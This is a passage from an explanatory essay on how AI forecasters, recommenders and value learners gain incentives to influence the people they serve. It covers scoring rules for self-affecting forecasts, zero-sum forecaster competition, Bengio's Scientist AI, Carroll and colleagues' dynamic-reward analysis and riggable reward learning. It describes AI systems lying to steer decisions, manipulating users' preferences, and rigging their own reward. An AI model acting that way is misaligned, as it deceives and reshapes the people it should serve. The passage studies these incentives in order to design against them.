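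This explains why animals explore, but only by giving them expectations that are very like goals. The creature eats because it "expects" to be fed. An AI would get the same protection only if it expected a varied world in which people go on choosing for themselves. The dinner assistant has no such expectations. Its reward depends on tonight's guess, so a user who always orders burgers is its equivalent of the dark room. Building in the right expectations would mean deciding in advance what the world ought to be like, which Musk hoped to avoid.

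### Scoring a forecaster that affects the outcome

Another approach is to accept that an AI will pursue a score and try to design the score so that it rewards only honest forecasting. Oesterheld and colleagues studied the limits of this approach. They write $f(p)$ for the true probability of an event once the forecaster has announced $p$. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if $f(p) = p$, meaning it is still right after people have reacted to it. The newspaper's forecasts of a bank run, at 10%, 60% and 90%, were all self-consistent.

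The scoring rules in question, including the Brier penalty, are strictly proper, which means that when forecasts have no effect on events, only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. When forecasts do affect events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that honesty is almost never optimal. For any strictly proper rule and any self-consistent forecast short of certainty, there is a world in which that is the only self-consistent forecast and yet some other forecast scores better. This holds even if moving the forecast by ten points moves the event's probability by less than ten. They also prove that if the function $f$ is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the probability that a best-scoring forecast short of certainty is also self-consistent is zero.

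The reason is easiest to see with the Brier penalty. At a self-consistent forecast, shading the report by a small amount $\varepsilon$ costs only about $\varepsilon^2$ in honesty. The shading also moves the event's probability by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and unless the event stands at exactly 50%, moving it towards certainty earns a gain proportional to $\varepsilon$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ the gain is bigger than the cost. If $\alpha$ is the rate at which the event follows the forecast, setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives the error of the best forecast:

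$$p - f(p) = \alpha\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With Chan's figures, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the same 12 points as before. The error is at most half of $\alpha$, so a forecaster whose announcements move events by one point in ten ($\alpha = 0.1$) will be off by at most five points.

With more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues had to rely partly on simulation. They generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes each and found the best forecast in the 948 where the search finished in time. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of the worlds it was more than about 0.14. These worlds mostly gave the forecaster a lot of influence, so the figures show how inaccurate the incentive can make forecasts, not how inaccurate real forecasters are.

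For events with two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing another strictly proper rule, but the stakes then become very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and they prove that every rule with a small enough error has this defect. An AI trained on such a rule might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

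Even where such a rule makes the forecaster nearly honest, the forecaster still prefers some outcomes to others. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule favours either the highest or the lowest. For the bank, that would be 10% or 90%, depending on the rule, so the forecaster would still be choosing the bank's fate to improve its score.

Repeated retraining, which under suitable conditions settles on a self-consistent forecast, removes the preference for one such forecast over another, because it never compares them. In the bank example, the initial guess then determines whether the bank is likely to survive, even though the forecaster gains nothing by steering the outcome. With the function that Oesterheld and colleagues use, a forecaster that starts at 50% finds that the true chance is then 47.6%, adjusts downwards, and ends up at 10%. One that starts at 70% finds a true chance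 of 71.8% and climbs to 90%.

### Setting forecasters against one another

Hudson begins with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can match their actual chance of dying, because a forecast above 70% triggers extra care and lowers the chance to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or below leaves it at 90%. The forecast with the lowest expected Brier penalty is exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without extra care. Its expected penalty is 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any forecast that triggers extra care.

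The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, the probability of death with extra care and the probability without it. A forecast affects the outcome only through the staff's reaction, so a forecast that specifies the reaction can't change the outcome it describes. But the forecaster can now influence which option the staff choose. If it answers honestly, the staff give extra care and its penalty is 0.16. If it says 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the staff withhold the extra care and the penalty is 0.09. The staff never discover that the 95% was a lie, because they never give the extra care.

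Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem for a single forecaster. A symmetric scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards a correct forecast of death as much as one of recovery. No such rule can make honesty the forecaster's best policy if the decision-maker always takes the option they prefer. Designers want symmetry because without it they have to write their preferences into the score. Hudson reviews two ways around the result. One is to choose at random among all the options, with known probabilities, which means sometimes taking terrible ones. The other is to reward the forecaster according to how much the decision-maker likes the outcome. This requires the decision-maker to state their preferences in full, and it can fail if the outcome changes those preferences or the decision-maker's ability to report them.

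Hudson's own solution needs at least two forecasters and works as follows.

1. Each forecaster predicts the outcome of every option.
2. For each option, the decision-maker keeps only the most favourable forecast that anyone has given, and then takes the option that looks best.
3. The outcome arrives, and the decision-maker works out an ordinary score for each forecast about the option taken.
4. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero.

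For $n$ forecasters, if $s_i$ is forecaster $i$'s ordinary score, the reward is

$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j$$

If the staff choose a more predictable option, every forecaster's ordinary score rises equally, and the subtraction cancels the gain. Each forecaster is then rewarded only for being more accurate than the others about whatever happens.

Suppose two forecasters serve the hospital and one of them lies, putting the risk under extra care at 95%. The staff go by the other's forecast of 20% and give the care, and the liar loses by 0.56. If both lie, the staff withhold the care, both forecast the result correctly, and both receive zero. Either could then win by 0.56 by reporting 20%, because the staff would give the care. The two therefore cannot settle into a shared lie. Hudson's proof has the same form. In equilibrium every forecaster's expected reward is zero, and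 any false forecast that changed the decision would give some other forecaster a way to earn more than zero. The proof also shows that zero-sum scoring is the only symmetric kind that achieves this whatever the decision-maker prefers, so developers are unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the model benefit from influencing a simulated decision-maker. Without zero-sum scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the decision-maker's gains both kept rising. Zero-sum training also stopped models that had already learned to steer the decision-maker from doing so. It worked faster than simply removing the incentive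 when the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of one model.

If the options aren't detailed enough, a forecaster can still influence the choice. In Hudson's example, a diner asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. The forecaster could steer them to a cheap dish by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Splitting the options more finely helps, and the number of comparisons grows slowly, to about ten for a thousand options.

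Differences in knowledge are a bigger difficulty, because the main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them knows nothing and rates every outcome equally likely, its ordinary score under a logarithmic rule is the same whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from a better-informed forecaster's score doesn't change the better-informed forecaster's incentives, so it again gains when the decision-maker picks a predictable option.

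The scheme also assumes that forecasters only forecast. If a forecaster can also act, zero-sum scoring gives it a new reason to interfere. Suppose every forecaster expects the senate to ratify a treaty, and one of them can send messages. It can beat the others by persuading a few senators to vote no and then forecasting defeat. Zero-sum scoring cancels the gain only from changes that help every forecaster equally, and this change helps only the forecaster that knows about it. Competing dinner assistants that could chat with their user would likewise have a reason to talk the user into a dish that no rival expects. Many current assistants can send messages or use other software, so it would be hard to guarantee that a deployed system only forecasts.

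### Training on the past only

Bengio and colleagues try to remove the incentive to steer events without relying on a score that rewards only honesty about future events. Training their Scientist AI would start with a step they call contextualisation, which sorts the data into established facts, such as measurements and proofs, and reports that a particular source made a claim. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would enter the data only as a claim in the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions. The Predictor would learn who says such things, and would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis to assess. Training then pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that a reasoner would reach by starting from broad assumptions and updating on the data.

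Consequence invariance forbids developers, when training a Predictor, to reward, penalise, rank or select it because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are actual, expected or desired. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, as well as keeping whichever saved version proved most accurate after release. For example, a Predictor trained on dinner orders up to January could not be rewarded or selected for burger orders that its answers caused in February.

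February's orders could still enter the data for the next training run, like any other observations. Over many runs this comes close to ordinary retraining, so people's tastes could still drift even though no run would reward steering them.

The condition resembles Carr's rule for inquiry. She counts accuracy only about matters the inquirer cannot influence, and Bengio and colleagues train only on records that the Predictor's answers cannot have caused. Both then recover the rest of the world through questions about dependence. The Predictor has to answer questions of the form "If the system announced $q$, how likely would $y$ be?" An announced forecast is self-consistent when

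$$q = Q\left(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's probability for the statement $y$ given the background information $x$, and $\mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)$ means that somebody sets the announced forecast to $q$ rather than observing it. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the data.

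For the bank, the Predictor would report that 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, and the Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor that decides what to release, would have to choose one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also notes that the problem of several self-consistent forecasts moves from the Predictor to the Scaffold. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the choice could be made without considering its consequences, for instance by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. For the bank that would presumably be 60%, the closest to even odds, and a run would then be more likely than not. Bengio and colleagues would also let the Scaffold choose the safer forecast, under explicit criteria that others can audit. It would then announce 10%, and the bank would probably survive. Choosing the safer forecast also steers the outcome,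 but the people responsible have to write down what they are steering towards.

Training on past records does not by itself guarantee good behaviour once a system's answers have effects, as Hudson's worry about habits that carry over into new settings implies. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues addresses this by bounding the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

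$R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given distance from the posterior, among all those that random initialisation could produce. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If $R$ were at most one in a billion and $C$ at most a thousand, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

How reassuring the theorem is depends on the estimates of $R$ and $C$, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments but have not measured. They expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many wrong answers that support one another, and random errors rarely do. They expect $C$ to be modest because training includes no signal about harm that would steer it towards the dangerous cases. They also prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. Nobody has yet tested these claims on a complete system.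 Contextualisation is still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues report that components are being built and tested.

Bengio and colleagues leave several dangers outside the theorem, including honest mistakes, misuse, and agents that other people build on top of the Predictor. Slow changes in what people value are also hard to fit into the theorem, because they can happen without any wrong answers. Suppose the Predictor truthfully tells a patient that most people like them choose radiation over surgery, and the patient comes to want radiation. The Predictor gained nothing from the change, and consequence invariance does not prevent it. The design includes a Guardrail, which withholds an answer when the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of a specified harm too far above the risk of staying silent. The Guardrail could prevent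 the patient's change of mind only if somebody had listed that change as a harm.

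## The view that reward added up over time favours changing people

In his reply to Ammann, Micah Carroll traced the most worrying kind of influence to systems whose reward adds up over many steps. Carroll and colleagues, including Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, develop that argument in full, and it does not depend on accuracy. An AI that plans ahead treats the people it serves as part of its environment, much as a self-driving car treats other drivers. People's preferences affect how much reward the AI's later actions will earn, so if it can change those preferences, it may do best to give up reward early on so that people rate it more highly afterwards.

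### A decision process in which the judge can change

Engineers usually model decisions over time as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for every step. The same step earns the same reward whenever it happens. The AI maximises the expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps.

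Carroll and colleagues add a variable, $\theta$, for the person's cognitive state, meaning everything in the person that affects how they would rate a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process is then

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $\Theta$ the set of cognitive states the person could reach, and $A$ the set of actions. The rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the rating a person in state $\theta$ would give a step.

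One step can therefore have several ratings, including ratings from states the person is not in when it happens. For example, when Alice asked for help with her diet, she would have given a terrible rating to a burger delivered a year later, but by the time it arrived she would have rated it highly.

A specialist might object that the ordinary model can already handle this, because the state of the world can include the person's mind and a single reward rule can depend on it. Carroll and colleagues answer that somebody still has to decide whose rating counts. An engineer who always rates each step by the person's cognitive state at that moment has made the current self the judge, perhaps without noticing. The problem does become an ordinary one once somebody has chosen a judge, but the mathematics does not determine which judge to choose.

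The variable $\theta$ covers much more than a person's values, so a proof that an AI gains by changing $\theta$ does not yet prove that it gains by changing values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available reward-learning technique would produce if applied to that person at that moment. Such techniques pick up hunger, moods and mistaken beliefs as well as values. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count it as a change of reward when somebody refuses breakfast because they have just eaten, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate such cases from changes of reward. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that people's moral judgments may differ from one session to the next, so a model trained on one session's answers may fail to fit later ones. Where engineers cannot observe $\theta$, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests comparing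 the choices that different states would lead to in one fixed situation, but that comparison may not show whether the person's values have changed.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist in one step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob rates each step as follows:

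| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By his original values | 10 | −100 |
| By his altered values | −100 | 100 |

Bob's original self would not want this material even if he became a believer, and the believer would want it even if he stopped believing. Over three steps, doing nothing is worth 30 by his original values and −300 by his altered ones. Showing conspiracy theories throughout is worth −300 by his original values and 300 by his altered ones. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by the ratings of every state the person could reach. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total, over all $H$ steps, of the ratings that a person in state $\theta$ would give if the AI followed policy $\pi$. The sets of best policies for the different states then have no member common to all of them:

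$$\bigcap_{\theta \in \Theta} \arg\max_{\pi} V_\theta(\pi) = \varnothing$$

An engineer who wants to train an AI for Bob has to pick a judge anyway. One natural choice is to count each step as Bob rates it at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The AI now loses 100 on the first step, which the original Bob hates, and gets 100 on every later step, because the altered Bob rates those. Its total over $H$ steps is $100(H-2)$, compared with $10H$ for doing nothing. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but showing conspiracy theories scores higher over three steps (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). The AI has to keep showing them, since Bob would otherwise go back to his old self.

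These ratings are invented, but Carroll and colleagues defend them as the sort of answers Bob might give if asked in each state. The example only has to show that real-time reward can go wrong.

They also give the same numbers to a case that looks more innocent. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She does not want to be nudged while she is tired, but after exercising she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Many readers will want to encourage Diana and protect Bob, though some will think the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone. A rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

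Someone who judges by total reward might say that converting Bob is right if his later enjoyment outweighs his initial objection. This argument relies on two assumptions that philosophers dispute. The first is that the value of a period of life is the sum of its ratings, and the second is that the ratings Bob gives before and after he is converted are on the same scale.

Another of the paper's examples shows the problem of scale more clearly. Suppose a person rates being left alone at 5 and a certain push at 0. Once pushed, they rate being left alone at 25 and another push at 20. They prefer being left alone in both states, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. But pushing at every step except the last maximises real-time reward, because it keeps the person in the state with the higher ratings. Over three steps this earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for doing nothing.

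Every rating has gone up by 20, which could equally mean that the push made the person happier or that it made them rate more generously. Carroll and colleagues would defer to the person, whose two selves agree. I put more weight on this example than on Bob's, because here the AI overrides a verdict that nobody involved disputes.

It also wouldn't help to make the original Bob's objection grow with the horizon so that converting him never increases total reward. The altered Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and each would keep strengthening his ratings to outweigh the other's.

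### What a long enough horizon does

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about real-time reward. Suppose there are only two cognitive states, an original one, $\theta_A$, and an altered one, $\theta_B$. Every action has a certain outcome, and the person can't go back once altered. Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future, for a policy $\pi$ that starts from outside state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s_A$ be the starting point, $s_B$ the outside state just after the action that alters the person, and $\Pi_A$ the set of policies that never alter them. If some policy $\pi$ and some positive number $\epsilon$ satisfy

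$$\bar{r}(\pi, s_B, \theta_B) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_A} \bar{r}(\pi', s_A, \theta_A) > \epsilon$$

then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. In words, if the altered person would give higher ratings on average than the AI could ever get from the unaltered one, an AI that looks far enough ahead does best by altering them. It bears the cost of the change once and collects the gain at every later step, so the total gain eventually exceeds any fixed cost.

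Strictly, the theorem does not cover Bob, because he can change back. But the AI still earns more reward by changing him, with a long-run average of 100 if it keeps him a believer and 10 if it does nothing.

"Long enough" could be very long. Compared with doing nothing, the first step of converting Bob loses 110 and each later step gains 90, so two later steps make up the loss. If each later step gained only 1, the AI would have to look at least 112 steps ahead for converting him to produce more total reward. If the unaltered person already gives the AI the highest possible reward, altering them can't increase it, however far ahead the AI looks.

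An AI can also change someone without trying to persuade them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person play Overcooked, a cooking video game. Each finished dish scores 25 points and needs three onions and one plate. The player also enjoys carrying either onions or plates, and comes to like whichever they carry. A player who loves carrying onions can get 3 extra points of enjoyment from each dish, while one who loves carrying plates can get only 1. If the player starts out liking only plates, real-time reward gives the robot a reason to block the plates until the player gives up and carries onions.

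### Why a short horizon is not a cure

Shortening the horizon protects Bob, since an AI that looks no more than two steps ahead leaves him alone, but it does not protect the reader of a news feed. In the paper's example, the feed's recommender can show either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, so they engage less from then on.

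Suppose, again with invented numbers, that clickbait permanently disillusions a trusting reader. A trusting reader gives a reward of 6 a day with news and 8 with clickbait, and a disillusioned reader gives 3 with news and 1 with clickbait. A recommender that counts only the current day's reward shows clickbait on the first day and news after that, which earns 8 and then 3 a day, or 35 over ten days. A recommender that counts today and tomorrow gets 11 from clickbait followed by news, but 14 from news followed by clickbait. It therefore shows news today, and if it repeats the comparison every day, it always shows news and earns 60 over ten days. In this example, the incentive to influence the reader comes from the short horizon and disappears when the horizon is one day longer. However, if the recommender plans for all ten days and nothing afterwards counts, its best plan is news for nine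 days and clickbait on the tenth, which earns 62.

The two examples involve different kinds of influence. Changing Bob raises the AI's reward, whereas the reader's disillusionment is a side effect that lowers it. A recommender that optimises only one day ahead doesn't account for that loss. The reader has also changed their belief about how good the recommendations are, but their values may be the same.

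Carroll and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the horizon matters:

1. It limits what the AI can do. If a kind of influence takes ten steps, an AI trained over five steps cannot discover it. This goes for teaching somebody a difficult idea as much as for manipulating them.
2. It determines whether influence has time to pay for itself, as in Bob's case.
3. It determines whether the AI's score includes the later costs of influence, as in the clickbait case.

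They construct a case in which all three matter. Doing nothing earns 1 a step. Altering the person takes two steps, each rated −10, and later steps earn 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. With a horizon of one step, the AI cannot alter the person. With two to five steps it can, but it would earn less than by doing nothing. With six to fifteen steps, altering the person earns more, for example 10 instead of 6 at a horizon of six. From sixteen steps onwards, the falling ratings mean that altering the person again earns less than doing nothing.

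An engineer who adjusts the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a recommender that looks further ahead might also learn to foster addictive habits in users. They regard it as an open question whether the recommenders in use have found such harmful strategies.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the viewer's whole session. Such a recommender appears to look one step ahead, because it picks the video with the highest prediction. But suppose its engineers keep retraining the predictor on records of recent sessions and releasing the new version. Each version learns how much watching followed a given video under the previous version, and picks videos accordingly. Carroll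 and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this loop leads to the same policy that reinforcement learning over the whole session would find.

A one-step system with a long-term score may behave like a planner, which weakens the reassurance in Carroll's reply to Ammann that most recommenders look only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are hard to get, that viewers and videos keep changing, and that sites often rearrange the results for variety. Nobody had measured how much these factors reduce the effect.

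### Letting the changing person be the judge

Real-time reward is one of three objectives that let the changing person do the judging. Its appeal is that the current self is the one who lives through each moment. Final reward instead has the person rate every step from the state they are in at the end, on the grounds that people often judge better in hindsight:

$$U_{F} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

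One-step reward, which Carroll and colleagues call myopic, makes the AI maximise $R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ at each step and ignore everything later. The hope is that an AI can't exploit the later effects of its actions if it doesn't consider them. The three objectives lead to different behaviour in the two examples.

| Objective | Bob | News reader |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Shows conspiracy theories at every step, if there are at least three | Shows news until the last step, then clickbait |
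| Final reward | Shows conspiracy theories, even if there is only one step | Shows news throughout |
| One-step reward | Does nothing, unless Bob is already a believer | Shows clickbait to a reader who still trusts it |

Final reward is the most permissive objective in Bob's case. Even with a single step, the AI can turn him into a believer in conspiracy theories who rates that step at 100, compared with 10 if it does nothing. Final reward never counts the original Bob's rating of −100. It does avoid clickbait, because the disillusioned reader later regrets it. One-step reward leaves the original Bob alone but keeps feeding conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. Carroll and colleagues also consider objectives that judge every step from one chosen standpoint, such as the person's initial values, but these fail in some cases too.

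### Matching the objectives to real training

Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to training methods in use, but they warn that the match depends on simplifying assumptions. The match is clearest for recommenders, because a click comes from the user at that moment, and that user is the one the recommender affects. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning therefore pursue something close to real-time reward. Most recommenders optimise only the next response, so they pursue something close to one-step reward.

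Chatbots are harder to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to get high scores from it. If each word or fragment of a word counts as a step, the raters judge every step after reading the whole reply, which is final reward. If the whole reply counts as one step, the same procedure is one-step reward. In Bob's case, these two classifications give opposite results.

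The difference depends on whether the rating reflects the rater's views before or after reading the reply. Carroll and colleagues leave this open for the one-step version. Raters can only judge a reply they have read, which favours the comparison with final reward. However, reading one reply will usually change a rater's opinion of that reply and little else, and Carroll and colleagues admit that they are stretching the idea of preference change. The comparison explains why training might teach a chatbot to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. It gives much less reason to expect a lasting change in anyone's values.

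The match also depends on the assumptions that what the AI observes reveals the person's cognitive state, that different people's states change in the same way, and that training covers the situations and states in which people will later use the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) departs from the second assumption by modelling a population whose members differ, whereas Carroll and colleagues model one AI and one person.

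The first assumption is doubtful when the raters are hired annotators, because the conversations they rate may contain little information about them. Training then rewards the chatbot for its effect on the annotators, and its effect on later users depends on which learned behaviours carry over.

If the assumptions fail, the reward model becomes a blend of different people at different moments. Carroll and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that influence incentives would "almost certainly" remain, since an accidental blend is unlikely to balance a person's selves correctly. Their definition of an influence incentive also includes side effects, so the claim could be true even if the influence were slight or harmless.

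The worry about Bob applies most directly to a chatbot that trains on ratings from its own users over long conversations. If users rate every reply and the chatbot maximises the total, it optimises real-time reward. If they rate the whole conversation at the end, it optimises final reward. In either case, the chatbot has many turns to change the person who rates it. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, they did not know of the reply-by-reply version as a common practice.

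## The view that an AI with the right goal can still choose which values people will hold

Anyone who dislikes what happens to Bob can blame the objective, since real-time reward lets his preferences after his conversion outweigh the ones he had before. A stronger form of the worry applies even if the AI has the goal its designers intended. A value learner that is honest, competent and devoted to serving human values, whatever those turn out to be, may still end up deciding which values people hold.

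### A goal that stays the same while its target moves

A value learner has good reason to study people closely, and it would soon find that their values come partly from biology and partly from upbringing, schooling, law, religion, the media and fashion. Everyone gets hungry, for example, but French and American adults tend to care about food in different ways. A powerful AI would itself be one of these influences, so it would discover that its own actions help to change the values it is supposed to serve.

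Alignment researchers usually expect a capable AI to protect its goal. In the standard example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because by his present values the results would be terrible. By the same reasoning, an AI that serves human values would resist being made to serve something else. But this wouldn't stop it from changing people's values, because doing so leaves its own goal untouched. Someone whose goal is to wear the latest fashion keeps that goal when they buy new clothes every spring. If they also edited an influential fashion magazine, they could make next spring's fashion something they already owned. The AI could likewise steer people towards values that are easier for it to satisfy.

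Suppose an AI manages a small town's leisure budget, with instructions to give residents what they value. It can restore the lake or open a music school, and either will shape what the town's children grow up to love. It predicts that the budget could satisfy 90% of the wishes of a town of anglers, but only 70% of those of a town of musicians. Neither plan involves deception, and residents would be happy with either. If the AI counts the values people will hold later, it restores the lake, because anglers are easier to please. If it ignores how easy those later values are to satisfy, it still has to choose a plan, and its choice still affects what many of the children will value.

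The AI's influence on people's values is therefore hard to avoid, however its goal is interpreted. But the AI has a reason to prefer easily satisfied values only if its goal refers to whatever people will come to value.

How much the AI can influence people's values depends on how persuasive it is, how much effort it makes and how much harm it is willing to do. Religions give a rough idea of what is possible without AI. Many have tried to make their members more honest, more law-abiding and more faithful to their spouses, and a few almost died out because they suppressed sexual desire so effectively. A designer could tell the AI to disregard any change in values caused by terrifying, deceiving or addicting people, since those methods do recognisable damage. But the AI could still influence values by choosing among the different ways of bringing up a healthy child.

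Genetic engineering and brain implants could give an AI far more choice over which values people will hold, because they might alter the biological part of human values too. Some psychologists think psychopathy is largely genetic. Suppose they are right, and doctors learn to edit the relevant genes in newborn babies. Most people would probably approve, and a value learner that weighed everyone's wishes might go ahead with the edits. After a few generations, hardly anyone would hold the values of the psychopathic minority, so the AI would then be serving a different set of human values. But a long series of changes, each looking good to the people alive at the time, could lead to values that nobody today would recognise as human.

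### Gail and the archery videos

A related argument is that acting on even a faithful account of someone's values changes those values. In one example, Gail likes archery, ukulele covers of video-game music, and crafts. A recommender works out exactly what appeals to her about each and suggests only videos that fit. To avoid feedback loops, its designers prevent it from learning from any interest she develops later. After three months, she has joined an archery club and entered a tournament, and she can no longer stand the ukulele covers. If the designers keep the old profile, the recommender will serve interests she no longer has, but if they update it, the recommender will learn from tastes that its own suggestions helped to create.

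Showing Gail random videos would not solve this, because she would still come to like some and tire of others. People revise their idea of what they care about in response to everything they see, including any description of what they care about.

The argument extends to moral norms. Suppose a parole board replaces a racially biased model for predicting reoffending with a fair one. Public confidence in the prison system might rise, and prison abolitionists might lose support, even though the new model only makes fairer predictions.

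This objection would apply to more than AI. A friend who took Gail to an archery range could have had the same effect, and Gail may have nothing to complain about. The case shows that a recommender cannot avoid changing its users, but not that it pushes them in any particular direction. A defender of the argument can reply that an AI's influence is larger and more uniform than a friend's, because one system may advise millions of people with the authority of the institutions that adopted it. But that would not give the AI the motive it has in the lake town, where it compares the people that residents might become and picks those it can satisfy best.

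### Treating values as a fixed unknown

The assistance game, a standard design, avoids this motive, at least in theory. It formalises Russell's three principles as a cooperative game between a person and a machine. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, contrasts it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In an assistance game, the machine treats the person's reward function as an unknown part of the environment instead of learning it first and optimising it afterwards.

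If the unknown is fixed, the machine can learn it but cannot change it. Suppose the dinner user likes each dish by a fixed amount. An assistant in this game gains nothing when the user orders burgers out of habit, because its reward depends on how much the user likes the food, not on whether it guessed the order.

If the user's likings do change, a machine that models them as constant would misread the extra burger orders as evidence that the user had liked burgers best all along, and would serve more of them. The machine has no incentive to cause the change, but its model cannot represent that it did.

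In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out when an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it can gain by steering what it learns. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child will score 10 if the parent says "banker" and 1 if the parent says "doctor".

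Let $h$ be the complete history of the AI's actions and observations. The learning process $\rho$ gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability, $P(R \mid h, \rho)$, once the history is complete. Let $\mu$ be one way the world might be, and let $\xi$ be the AI's initial probabilities for the different possible worlds. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule $\eta$ that links reward functions directly to worlds, so that for every $R$ and $h$

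$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The right reward function depends on which world the AI is in, and the AI's actions can only help it find out which world that is.

A weaker condition is that the AI cannot push the result in any direction on average. Write $\bar{R}(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ for the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities at the end of history $h$. The process is unriggable if, at every point $h_m$ along the way, the expected value

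$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, \bar{R}(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse can fail.

Which of these applies depends on what the parents would say. If the child knows that they agree but not which career they favour, it learns the same fact about the world whichever parent it asks, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of each career whoever it asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child in effect chooses its own reward function.

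### What a riggable learner does

Armstrong and colleagues tested these cases in a small grid containing both parents, a pile of money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An ordinary learner treats the two careers as equally likely to be right until it visits a parent, then adopts that parent's answer. A second learner takes the right answer to be whatever the mother would say if it went to her, which makes its learning uninfluenceable. Both learned by trial and error.

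| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Score by its own reckoning | Score by the mother's answer | Second learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

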